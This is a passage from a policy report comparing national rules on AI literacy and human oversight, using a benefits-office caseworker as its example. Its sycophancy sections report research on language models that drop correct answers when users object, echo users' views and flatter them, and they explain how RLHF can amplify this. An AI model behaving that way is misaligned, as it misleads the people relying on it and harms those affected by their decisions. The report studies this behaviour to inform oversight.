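The ICO's list fits the evidence on automation bias better than a rule that only required courses would, because workload and authority affect how people review automated output. An auditor using the list could have objected to the volume targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme even if all staff had passed a course.

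The toolkit also includes an early version of a seeded-error test. It lists as an "option to consider" that organizations run "mystery shopping exercises", deliberately supplying misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees with the AI. In the benefits office, a supervisor could insert a file whose summary omits the brother's letter and recommends refusal. A caseworker passes by granting the claim; signing the refusal is a failure that a quiz would not reveal.

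The ICO doesn't specify how many mystery shopper files an office needs, what share of them reviewers should catch, or what happens to reviewers who miss them. It also doesn't suggest including correct recommendations to check whether reviewers reject those too. Without them, a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would pass the test but seriously harm claimants.

The ICO expects measures including training and override logs, but it treats mystery shopping, such as giving reviewers a fake claim with a wrong recommendation, as optional. Most organizations preparing for an audit will understandably start with the expected measures, and may well stop there, because a fake claim takes effort to prepare and must not lead to a real payment or refusal. A British organization can therefore show the regulator that it has taken every expected measure without finding out whether its reviewers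 notice wrong recommendations.

### What British civil servants and workers learn

The UK's central guidance for its own officials is the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government*, which the UK Government (2025) published in February. It is for departments and other public bodies, not private companies. The first of its ten principles is "You know what AI is and what its limitations are". Under the ninth, officials "should take the free AI courses on Civil Service Learning", the government's online training site. Every civil servant is formally allowed up to five days of learning a year, which could be used for these courses.

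The Playbook names hallucination and explains it better than most official texts do. A language model returns the most likely output for a given input, based on patterns in its training data, so the result can look plausible but be factually wrong. This explanation shows officials why fluent writing is no sign of accuracy. Elsewhere, the Playbook tells officials to treat AI output about a person as a "statistically informed guess" instead of a fact. A caseworker could apply that advice to a summary that mentions a second job.

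The other limitations the Playbook lists, such as biased data, poor explainability and a lack of domain expertise, are also properties of the machine. The Playbook addresses the human side in its advice on high-risk uses, where a person should oversee and validate the output. Departments should "make sure that these people can effectively identify risks and intervene". This is a higher standard than attending a course because it describes an ability, but the accompanying recommendation gives no way to check whether anyone has that ability.

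The Playbook's guidance on user research offers a possible method. The UK Government advises teams to observe how people respond to a system's output and how much they trust it. It notes that a highly accurate model can still produce poor results if users misinterpret its output or ignore its recommendations because they don't trust it. The same research could also reveal the opposite problem, where users follow wrong recommendations. But this advice is for the people who design a product, and the manager who arranges training for caseworkers may never read it.

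The government sorts learners into five groups: beginners, staff outside the digital professions who are likely to use AI in their work, data professionals, digital professionals and leaders. Caseworkers belong in the second group, whose training should pay particular attention to generative AI, "its limitations and prompt engineering". The European Commission's programme for its own employees puts caseworkers among the generalists. The government's grouping is better because the government recognises that people in "operational delivery" have needs of their own, but it still puts caseworkers who decide claims in the same group as policy officials who draft briefings.

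A list of limitations can also go out of date quickly. In early 2025 the Playbook stated that AI systems "currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness", which is a poor description of the models of late 2026. Teaching it could be harmful, because a caseworker who has learned that AI can't reason may expect its mistakes to look stupid and be unprepared for a tool that gives a careful, well-ordered argument for a wrong refusal.

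For the wider workforce, England has a voluntary standard of six basic skills, the UK Government's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026). It came out of work by Skills England, a government agency, and is meant to help training providers design courses. Four of the skills concern practical tasks: writing clear instructions, using AI for routine tasks, using simple automation software and adjusting a tool's settings. The other two, which come under responsible and ethical use, are understanding the risks of AI and using it to analyse information, which includes checking outputs for accuracy and "spotting errors".

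The benchmark does not mention hallucination, automation bias or sycophancy. Its closest approach to over-reliance is one good sentence on how knowing the risks helps people choose between relying on AI and using "their own judgement". It gives no further detail on how to make that choice, so a course could plausibly claim to cover the skill whether the instructor spent an afternoon on it or only read the sentence aloud.

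Anyone who completes an approved course on all six skills receives a virtual badge. The government says the courses and badges assure employers that a worker can handle simple AI tools in a "safe, effective and responsible way", but completing a course is weak evidence of that. Velasco and colleagues report that the courses are short and that industry develops them. The assessment they describe checks the courses against the benchmark and does not test learners. The government and partners such as Google, Microsoft and IBM aim to train 10 million workers by 2030, up from an earlier target of 7.5 million. A practical test for every learner would be expensive at that scale, and completion badges are easier to provide.

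Velasco and colleagues cite the benchmark as proof that a government benchmark "can work". This is hard to reconcile with their complaint about the lack of evidence for any literacy programme, and with their advice to postpone certificates until someone has a validated way to measure learning. They warn that a certificate introduced now would lend "the look of rigour to untested courses". The same objection seems to apply to the British badge. The UK has at least shown so far that a government can write a short standard and get companies to build courses on it.

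They also place the benchmark in the middle of their own three-tier scheme, which sorts workers by how consequential their use of AI is. The middle tier covers people who use AI in their jobs, such as someone who drafts an office newsletter with it. People who oversee high-risk systems belong in the top tier, where the employer should document an assessment of their competence and review it at least once a year, or when the system changes. By that standard, a caseworker who oversees a high-risk system would need more preparation than the badge represents.

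### Canada's four levels of training

Canada's rule is binding, and more specific than the others about who gets how much training. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive applies to federal institutions that use automated systems to make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. It exempts agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General, and doesn't bind provinces or companies.

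The definition of an automated decision system covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers systems that make or support a decision. If the benefits office were a Canadian federal office, the directive would still cover its tool even though a caseworker signs every decision. Human review therefore doesn't remove the duty to train, although it can under the US guidance on federal hiring.

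In the text of April 2023, institutions must provide "adequate employee training in the design, function, and implementation" of the system, so that employees can "review, explain and oversee its operations". How much is adequate depends on the system's impact level:

| Impact level | Typical effects of a decision | Training | Role of a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | None | Not required |
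| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | Documentation on design and functionality | Not required |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | Documentation, and staff must complete training courses | Must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | Documentation, recurring courses and a means to verify completion | Must make the final decision |

The institution determines the level with a mandatory questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers affect both the training caseworkers receive and whether a human must make the final decision. If a wrong refusal costs a claimant one month's income support and an appeal then restores it, the office might regard the effects as reversible and short-term. That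 points to Level II, where caseworkers would get a manual. But if the office considered that a tenant who misses a month's rent can lose her home, the effects would look difficult to reverse. At Level III, the same caseworkers would have to complete courses, and only a human could make the final decision.

The jump between these levels makes some sense, since a Level II system may decide without any human and so needs no trained overseer. But many offices keep a person in the process anyway, out of caution or habit, and that person signs decisions with only documentation as a guide. The European Commission warned EU employers that asking staff to read the instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient", and there is little reason to think it works better in Canada.

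An office that wants to save money has an incentive to answer the questionnaire optimistically. The directive counters this to some extent by requiring the institution to publish the results. A welfare charity could then read that the office considers the loss of a month's income a moderate, short-term effect, and object.

The words "design, function, and implementation" describe the system, not its user, and the directive names neither hallucination nor automation bias. An instructor could satisfy the clause by explaining how the tool extracts amounts from payslips, where its data come from and who maintains it, without telling caseworkers that they will tend to agree with it. The purpose of the training requires more than this, because caseworkers cannot "oversee" a system whose recommendations they accept by default. To meet that purpose, an institution would have to add its own lesson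 on automation bias.

Even at Level IV, where decisions may be irreversible, the directive requires only a means to verify that training "has been completed". An attendance database would meet this requirement, although it would not show whether caseworkers had learned the material or had time to apply it.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) compares the old wording with changes proposed in November 2024. The draft replaces "adequate employee training" with training for "each employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to" automated decision systems. An institution could argue under the old clause that training its technical team was adequate, but the new clause would cover everyone who uses the system or decides with its help, including caseworkers. The subject of the training would also change from how the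 system is designed to how to "use, oversee, explain or maintain" it.

Another part of the proposal, which isn't about training, may do more to reveal automation bias. It would require institutions to document client complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides of the system, and to use their findings to correct problems. Complaints can reveal some of the errors that staff missed, which a log of overrides can't. If, in 1,000 cases, caseworkers rightly overrode four recommendations and twelve claimants later proved that the recommendations accepted in their cases were wrong, the office would know of 16 errors, of which its staff caught four. The staff's detection rate would be at most 25%, and lower if other wronged claimants didn't complain.

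This method costs almost nothing and uses real decisions, but it depends on wronged people finding out and having the energy to object. It also misses mistakes in the claimant's favour, since few people complain about a payment they should not have received.

Canada also has a non-binding guide on generative AI for federal institutions, which comes closer than the binding directive to describing how people fail. The guide advises federal employees to learn the tools' strengths and limitations and how to identify weaknesses in their output. It also warns that over-reliance can interfere with employees' judgement and erode their skills, a warning the directive does not contain.

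### Australia's rule for all staff

Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government, from the Digital Transformation Agency, applies to most national government bodies, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. It doesn't bind private companies. In the 2024 version, the agency strongly recommended basic AI training for all staff. A second version, which took effect in December 2025, made training in responsible AI use mandatory for all staff and also requires government bodies to consider further training for particular roles.

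The Australian rule therefore covers more people in each agency than the Canadian one, including those who use AI only to draft emails, but it is less closely tied to the system each employee uses. It requires training on responsible use, and whether staff learn about hallucination or automation bias depends on the course. The additional training for particular roles is probably more important for the caseworker, and the agency has to consider what she needs without a fixed list. Agencies must provide training, which they can demonstrate with records of who took it.

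Unlike a narrower rule, universal training reaches the many people who start using AI before anybody has classified their use as significant. A caseworker, for example, may paste a letter into a general chatbot months before her office buys a specialised tool.

### Singapore's advice on supervising agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It addresses what a person should supervise when a system carries out many steps by itself, which the EU's oversight rules leave open. Under the framework, an organization should define the points at which an agent must stop for human approval, such as before an irreversible action.

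The framework notes that approval can become a formality when people tire of frequent requests or develop automation bias, meaning they trust an agent too much after watching it perform reliably. Its recommendations include training overseers to identify common failure modes and regularly auditing whether human oversight still works. Both measures are voluntary, but together they come closer to what a benefits office would need than the other national texts do.

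An AI agent in a benefits office might request a caseworker's approval before it sends a refusal letter. A caseworker trained in the spirit of the framework would know that any mistake probably happened earlier, perhaps when the agent recorded a loan from the applicant's brother as wages, and would ask to see that step. An audit could then check how often she does this in her third month, after hundreds of approvals without a problem.

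The advice is still general, so each company must decide which failure modes are common in its agents, how often to audit and what result is good enough. This flexibility is sensible for a new technology, since an agent that books travel fails differently from one that assesses claims. However, no rule requires companies to carry out audits.

Singapore's framework also recommends training that preserves core skills, because employees may no longer learn how to do basic tasks when agents take them over. Employees need these skills for oversight, because a caseworker who has never calculated a claimant's income by hand will struggle to see that an agent has calculated it wrongly.

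### Japan's guidelines and South Korea's Act

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first issued in April 2024 and have since revised, are non-binding recommendations for companies that develop, provide or use AI in their business. South Korea's AI Basic Act, by contrast, is a statute that has been in force since 22 January 2026 and includes duties for suppliers of high-impact AI.

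Under the Japanese guidelines, businesses should pay attention to the risk of depending too much on AI, for example through automation bias, and take any necessary measures. They should also educate the people involved with AI so that they have enough literacy for their role. The guidelines also discuss false output from generative AI. A Japanese company could therefore use them to write a syllabus covering both model and human failures, but they contain no test, and no authority can fine a company for ignoring them.

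The Korean Act requires operators of high-impact AI to have people supervise it, manage risks, protect users, explain results as far as is technically possible and keep records of these measures. High-impact uses include hiring, loan decisions and some public decisions about citizens, such as eligibility for services, so a benefits tool would probably qualify. But the Act doesn't specify what supervisors must know, and its supervision duty doesn't mention automation bias or hallucination. An operator could therefore appoint a supervisor and document the appointment without teaching that person what to look for.

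The Korean duties fall mainly on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An office that only uses a tool it has bought may count as a user, with no oversight duty under the Act. In that case, the supplier must arrange human supervision of the system, even though it doesn't control the quotas or training of the office's caseworkers. Under the EU's high-risk rules, the office itself would have to assign trained overseers. The Korean government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so penalties are unlikely to have clarified yet how it interprets human supervision.

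### Naming a failure and requiring a response

In these six countries, binding texts tend to be less precise about failure modes than advisory ones. Canada's directive and South Korea's Act require training or supervision but do not specify how a reviewer is likely to fail, whereas Singapore's framework and Japan's guidelines, which are non-binding, name automation bias. The ICO likewise names automation bias in its audit toolkit but not in the draft chapter that sets out the legal criteria for a human decision.

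The pattern has exceptions. England's voluntary skills benchmark mentions no failures, while the EU's binding Article 14 mentions automation bias. Six countries are too few to establish a rule, and some of the differences reflect the audience. England's benchmark is for workers who use simple tools, so its designers may have avoided technical terms. Singapore's framework is for organizations that supervise agents and need those terms.

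Binding texts are vague partly because they have to cover many technologies. Canada's directive applies to both neural networks and fixed sets of rules, such as a formula for adding up a claimant's wages, which don't hallucinate. This is a fair reason to leave out hallucination, but not automation bias, which ordinary software can also cause, as the British Post Office prosecutions showed.

Difficulty of proof is probably another reason that binding texts don't name automation bias. A regulator can easily establish that an employee never took a course, but would struggle to show from a single case that she was biased towards the machine. Voluntary guidance doesn't have to be enforced, so it can mention automation bias without raising this problem. Binding texts could adopt the test in the ICO's draft, which is whether the reviewer considered the relevant data, something an organization can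 record. Such a rule could give automation bias as the reason for the requirement, and the regulator would check the reviewer's behaviour.

None of the six countries requires reviewers to show that they can recognise a wrong output. At its highest level, Canada verifies that reviewers have completed their courses, and England awards a badge for completing them. Only two optional checks, the ICO's mystery shopping and Singapore's audits of human oversight, would expose a caseworker who knows about automation bias but still signs a wrong refusal.

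## Whether the rules cover sycophancy

None of the binding duties to train or supervise staff in the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia or South Korea mentions sycophancy. A benefits office may still have to teach its caseworkers that a tool can agree with them too readily, depending on how broadly words like "risks" and "limitations" apply. Those words are more likely to cover a risk that researchers have measured and explained than one that few people have heard of.

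### Why models agree too readily

The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores higher. If the people choosing tend to favour answers that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree.

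According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in Anthropic's human preference data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model on such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters who see one truthful and one agreeable answer pick the agreeable one 55% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, its predicted score is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If training runs to its theoretical optimum, it multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by

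exp(0.2/β)

where β is a setting that determines how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behaviour. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time would agree 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real raters also care about many other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a remedy for this kind of amplification, which is to train the chatbot as usual but not let it agree with users' positions more than it did before.

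However, RLHF may not be the main cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that training on human preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and that most of the sycophancy was already present earlier in training. The two accounts are compatible, since a model could learn to agree from human writing and then learn to agree more from human ratings. The cause makes little difference to what a caseworker should learn, but it matters more for regulators because better ratings would remove only the sycophancy that ratings create.

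### How much models agree

*Don't Blame The Preferences* measures three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, repeating the user's opinion, and protecting the user's self-image. The first two matter most in a benefits office.

Parikh's comparison of 106 models, which found an average rise of 24 points, is the broadest recent measurement of how models respond to a user's stated preference. For how they respond to objections, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which simply asking "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers on average, across ten models and seven tasks. The experiment dates from 2024, and some of those changes presumably corrected mistakes. But a caseworker who asks the question to double-check a correct summary may end up with a wrong one.

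A test called ELEPHANT measures how much models protect the user's self-image. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), eleven models did this 45 points more than people, and in 48% of moral conflicts they affirmed whichever side the user took. If a benefits tool behaved this way, it could side with both caseworkers in a disagreement about a €900 deposit.

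None of these percentages shows how often a particular tool will wrongly agree with a caseworker. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that an automated judge usually scores the answers, although nobody has checked its scores against how people perceive sycophancy. It also cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. This makes benchmarks harder to compare, but trainers can use it to teach caseworkers that typing "Is this deposit income?" is safer than typing "This deposit is income."

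### How people rate sycophantic answers

The most detailed study of how people react to sycophancy is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng and colleagues released as a preprint in October 2025 and Science published in March 2026. They first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. In the Science version, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The preprint also covers 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have since replaced. The human advice came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, so it mostly reflects American norms.

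Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments, described in the preprint. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where others had judged them to be in the wrong. They read an AI answer that either supported them or told them they were at fault. Those who read the supportive answer rated their own behaviour about two points more favourably on a seven-point scale and were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

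In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of chat. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. Users of the sycophantic model rated their own behaviour about one point more favourably and were 10% less willing to make amends.

Participants preferred the sycophantic model in both experiments. They rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. They also had more confidence in its ability, by 6% in the first experiment and 8% in the second.

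Participants didn't seem to notice that the sycophantic model was flattering them. Some called it "objective" and "fair", and participants mentioned objectivity about as often whichever model they had used. This evidence is indirect, because the questionnaire didn't ask whether the model was agreeing too much. It is still a bad sign for any rule that relies on untrained staff to notice sycophancy themselves.

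In the chat experiment, however, the researchers had instructed the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared support with condemnation, and some participants may have preferred the sycophantic model mainly because the other one was unpleasant. The experiment did not test a model that takes no side, which is what a caseworker would want for reading a file. Her self-image is also less at stake when she reviews a bank statement than when she quarrels with a friend.

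None of the personal traits that the researchers measured, including how often people used AI and how many AI models they had heard of, significantly changed how sycophancy affected participants' opinions of the model. Those two traits are limited measures of AI literacy, but the result suggests that acquainting staff with AI in general will not protect them. According to The Decoder, giving the answers a neutral, machine-like tone or telling people that they came from an AI did not help either.

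### The attorneys general and the people who rate answers

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter to A.I*, 2025) wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They define sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through "overly flattering or agreeable responses", and a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, which would include a hallucination (Attorneys General, 2025).

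The first of their 16 requests does ask for mandatory training on both failures, but only for "all persons that provide RLHF", meaning the people whose ratings teach a model which answers to give. Training these raters makes sense if their preferences cause sycophancy, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports that most of it arises earlier, in which case the training would leave most of the problem in place. A caseworker who clicks a thumbs-up button might technically provide feedback too, but the attorneys general are unlikely to have expected developers to train every such user.

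Other requests could help employers indirectly. The attorneys general want companies to test models for sycophancy, publish the results before release and publish statistics on complaints about it. A benefits office could use these figures to choose a tool and to show caseworkers how often it agrees with users who are wrong. The attorneys general also want a permanent warning on the screen where people type. The warning would only have to mention "unintended and potentially harmful outputs", so it could leave out that the tool may agree with a wrong hunch.

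Such joint letters have no legal force, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. But the attorneys general warned that companies may be breaking existing state laws, including those that require them to warn users of risks and forbid them to sell defective products. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes. They were mainly concerned about suicides, delusions and harm to children, so their silence about employers does not mean they considered sycophancy harmless at work.

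### China's ban on excessive catering to users

China's rules on human-like AI services are binding. Five government agencies issued them, and they took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They apply to AI companions and other services that imitate a person and offer the public ongoing emotional interaction. According to an English summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 8 forbids providers from "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependency or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships.

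City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), connects these elements in a single prohibition against catering excessively to users and thereby inducing dependency or addiction that damages relationships. On that reading, catering alone does not violate the clause. The rules also exclude work assistants without ongoing emotional interaction, so a benefits tool would normally fall outside them.

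Another clause, closer to the caseworker's situation, prohibits providers from using emotional manipulation or other means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate rights and interests. Even if the rules applied to the benefits office, this clause would protect the caseworker, who is the user, and not the claimant, who loses her income support without ever using the tool.

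Violations can lead to fines of up to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, if they endanger someone's life or health and cause harm. City-Yuwa's translation also commits the state to promoting AI literacy among the public. It does not require employers to train their staff. Providers must have suitable personnel to manage content, but it does not specify what those people must know about catering to users.

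### The EU code for model developers

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists ten model "propensities", or tendencies, that could lead to large-scale risks. The list includes a tendency to "hallucinate", discriminatory bias and "lack of performance reliability", but not sycophancy.

The list is expressly non-exhaustive, and a developer could reasonably file sycophancy under unreliability or under "misalignment with human intent". The developer's risk assessment would then have to address it. The code's category of "harmful manipulation" fits less well, even though it mentions "high-stakes decision-makers", which might describe a senior official or possibly a caseworker. That category concerns strategic attempts to distort people's beliefs, and a tool that merely repeats the caseworker's own belief has no strategy behind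 it.

Few employers would learn anything from such an assessment anyway. The European Commission says the code is voluntary and its safety chapter is relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. Those providers send their reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. A benefits office that bought a tool built on one of these models would not receive the full report, and the chapter does not require the office to train anyone.

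### Whether general words are enough

The texts that address sycophancy concern developers and consumer services, so any duty for employers to teach about it would have to come from more general wording.

The best argument that the rules cover sycophancy comes from Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires providers to disclose a high-risk system's limitations and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. If a tool has a chat window, its provider can easily foresee that users will type their suspicions into it. The provider can also know the effect, because researchers have measured it in over a hundred models. A provider that left this out of the manual would have a weak defence, unless its own tests had shown that users' suspicions do not bias the tool's answers.

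But the provider could comply with one vague sentence, such as "results may vary with the wording of the question". That description also fits the effect of spelling mistakes, so it wouldn't alert a caseworker to sycophancy in particular. Even if the manual were more specific, the caseworker might not read it, and the office's training might not cover it.

The argument that Article 4 covers sycophancy rests on the word "risks" in the definition of AI literacy. Lawmakers use a broad word like this because they can't list every failure in advance, and excluding a common, well-documented one would defeat that purpose. Because the office must also consider the context of use, an authority could fairly ask why the course covered image generators but not the chatbot.

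The word "risks" covers far more than any course could teach, including privacy breaches, discrimination and copyright claims, and Article 4 does not rank them. An employer that taught some of these and left out sycophancy could argue that the law allows that choice. It could also cite the Commission's answers on training content, which mention only hallucination. The July 2026 amendment further strengthens the employer's position because it requires only that measures support the development of literacy.

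The word "interpret" in the training clause of M-25-21, the US memorandum for federal agencies, supports the broader reading better than the phrase "manage associated risks" does. A caseworker who mistakes the tool's agreement for an independent opinion has misinterpreted the output, even if she understands every sentence of it.

An agency could argue, however, that because OMB deleted automation bias from the clause in 2025, the clause does not implicitly require training on sycophancy, which is less familiar. The deletion does not prove that OMB meant to narrow the subject, but the memorandum gives claimants no right to challenge the agency's reading, and OMB has little reason to challenge it for them.

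All three phrases are broad enough to include sycophancy, but an employer could probably leave it out of a course without violating Article 4 or M-25-21. Article 13 is stricter, but only for the provider. An authority that wanted to use Article 4 against such an omission would have its best case in an office like this one, where staff discuss individual people with a chatbot before making decisions about them.

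### Whether automation bias clauses cover it

Article 14's clause on automation bias concerns people deferring to a system, whereas sycophancy is a model's tendency to defer to its user. The clause still covers part of the problem, because a caseworker who asks about a hunch and accepts the tool's confirmation without opening the file has over-relied on its output, even though the hunch was hers.

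However, she may not recognise herself in a lesson on automation bias, which would warn her against deferring to the machine. She believes she decided first and its output then supported her decision, which looks like the independent judgement the course encouraged.

Common-sense advice against automation bias can make sycophancy worse. A trainer might tell caseworkers to form their own view of a file before looking at the tool's recommendation. This protects them as long as they keep that view to themselves. If a caseworker then types, "I think the deposit is undeclared income, do you agree?", she has given the tool a hint that will distort its answer. The advice should also tell caseworkers to ask the tool a neutral question or not to ask at all.

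The office's records could also mislead an auditor. Suppose the tool correctly recommends granting a claim, the caseworker objects, and the tool changes its recommendation to refusal. If the office logs only the first recommendation, her refusal looks like an override, which the auditor might count as evidence that she resists automation bias. If it logs only the last one, she and the tool appear to agree. The auditor would need the whole conversation to see that she had talked the tool out of the right answer. Clinicians sometimes do the same with correct diagnoses.

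A rule about what the reviewer does with the evidence avoids this problem. The criterion in the ICO's draft guidance, that reviewers consider the relevant data, applies equally whether the caseworker deferred to the tool or the tool's output shifted to match her view.

The instruments differ in how firmly they bind, which failures they name and what proof they require:

| Instrument | Binding force | Failures named | Proof required |
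|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Law for providers and deployers | None | None specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Law for providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | None | Instructions for use |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law for the same providers, from December 2027 | Automation bias | No test of overseers |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Law for deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | None | System logs, but no test of overseers |
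| GDPR, Article 22 | Law for organizations that process personal data | None | No proof of training |
| European Commission's literacy Q&A | Guidance | Hallucination | None; internal record suggested |
| German literacy guidance | Guidance | None | None; records and evaluation recommended |
| Dutch literacy guide of October 2025 | Guidance | None in its four steps | None; evaluation recommended |
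| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, for developers of the most advanced models | Hallucination | Reports to the AI Office |
| US M-24-10 (replaced in April 2025) | Bound federal agencies | Automation bias | Assessment of operators |
| US M-25-21 | Binds federal agencies | None in the training clause | Assessment of operators, content unspecified |
| US AI Training Act | Law for OMB | None; names discrimination and privacy risks | Participation figures and feedback |
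| OPM hiring memorandum | Guidance for federal agencies | None by name | Written reasons for rebutting high-impact status |
| US Department of Labor framework | Voluntary | Hallucination, over-reliance | None |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Voluntary | Hallucination, automation bias, over-reliance, aversion | None; assessment of operators recommended |
| FDA guidance on decision support software | Nonbinding, for software companies | Automation bias | No proof of training |
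| US attorneys general's letter | No legal force, to 13 AI companies | Sycophancy, delusional outputs | Published test results requested |
| UK GDPR with the ICO's draft guidance | Law, with nonbinding draft guidance | None in the draft chapter | Record of the reviewer's involvement expected |
| ICO audit toolkit | Guidance | Automation bias | Override log expected; mystery shopping optional |
| UK government AI Playbook | Guidance for public bodies | Hallucination | None |
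| England's AI skills benchmark | Voluntary | None | Course completion, for a badge |
| Canada's directive | Binds federal institutions | None | Verified course completion at the highest level |
| Canada's generative AI guide | Guidance for federal institutions | Over-reliance | None |
| Australia's government AI policy | Binds most national government bodies | Depends on the course | No test specified |
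| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Automation bias | None; audits of oversight recommended |
| Japan's business guidelines | Voluntary | Automation bias, false output | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Law, mainly for suppliers | None in the supervision duty | Records of oversight measures |
| China's rules on human-like services | Law for providers of those services | Excessive catering that causes dependency | Safety assessments |

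## What training does to people's reliance on AI

Governments that require or recommend training assume that trained people will catch more of a machine's mistakes. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, mostly on students, pilots and doctors, with mixed results. In one experiment, a lesson on automation bias reduced errors of commission by about a third but had no effect on errors of omission. In another, trainees who experienced a failure did better than those who were just warned, but only with that kind of failure. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when the AI gave them wrong answers.

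### Teaching people about the bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes experiments with a simple flight simulator. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. An automated monitor alerted them when something needed a response. They knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so it made sense to check the gauges and map before following the monitor.

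In the first experiment, half of 80 students had the monitor and half worked without it. On six occasions the monitor gave no alert when a response was due. Students with the monitor missed 2.44 of these events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the monitor recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average. They did this even though they underestimated the monitor's reliability, guessing that it alerted them to about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. That is a bad sign for any course that only tells caseworkers that AI makes mistakes. The monitor still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

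The second experiment compared three sets of instructions for 144 students. One group was told that they could check the monitor's messages against the instruments, and another that they must. The third group was also told that they must check, but first learned that people over-rely on automated aids, what errors of omission and commission are, and how to prevent them. Out of six wrong messages, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 respectively. Only the third group did reliably better than the others, so explaining the bias helped more than just ordering students to check. Even so, the third group still followed more than 40% of the wrong messages.

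The lesson had no effect on errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Adding the word "Verify" to each message made no difference to either kind of error, nor did giving the student a partner to help watch the instruments. The participants were undergraduates in a simulator, so the exact numbers mean little for a benefits office. But the results offer no support for a software company that plans to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act with an on-screen reminder.

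Holding people accountable may also reduce automation bias in some settings, but having them sign a decision is a weak form of accountability. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that making students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance did reduce automation bias.

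### Experiencing a failure

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared only warning people that an automated aid might fail with also letting them experience its failures. In the study, 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students first spent four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly during practice. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

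In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms. These percentages represent only eight students and two, but so large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning, but in a benefits office such a failure would harm a claimant.

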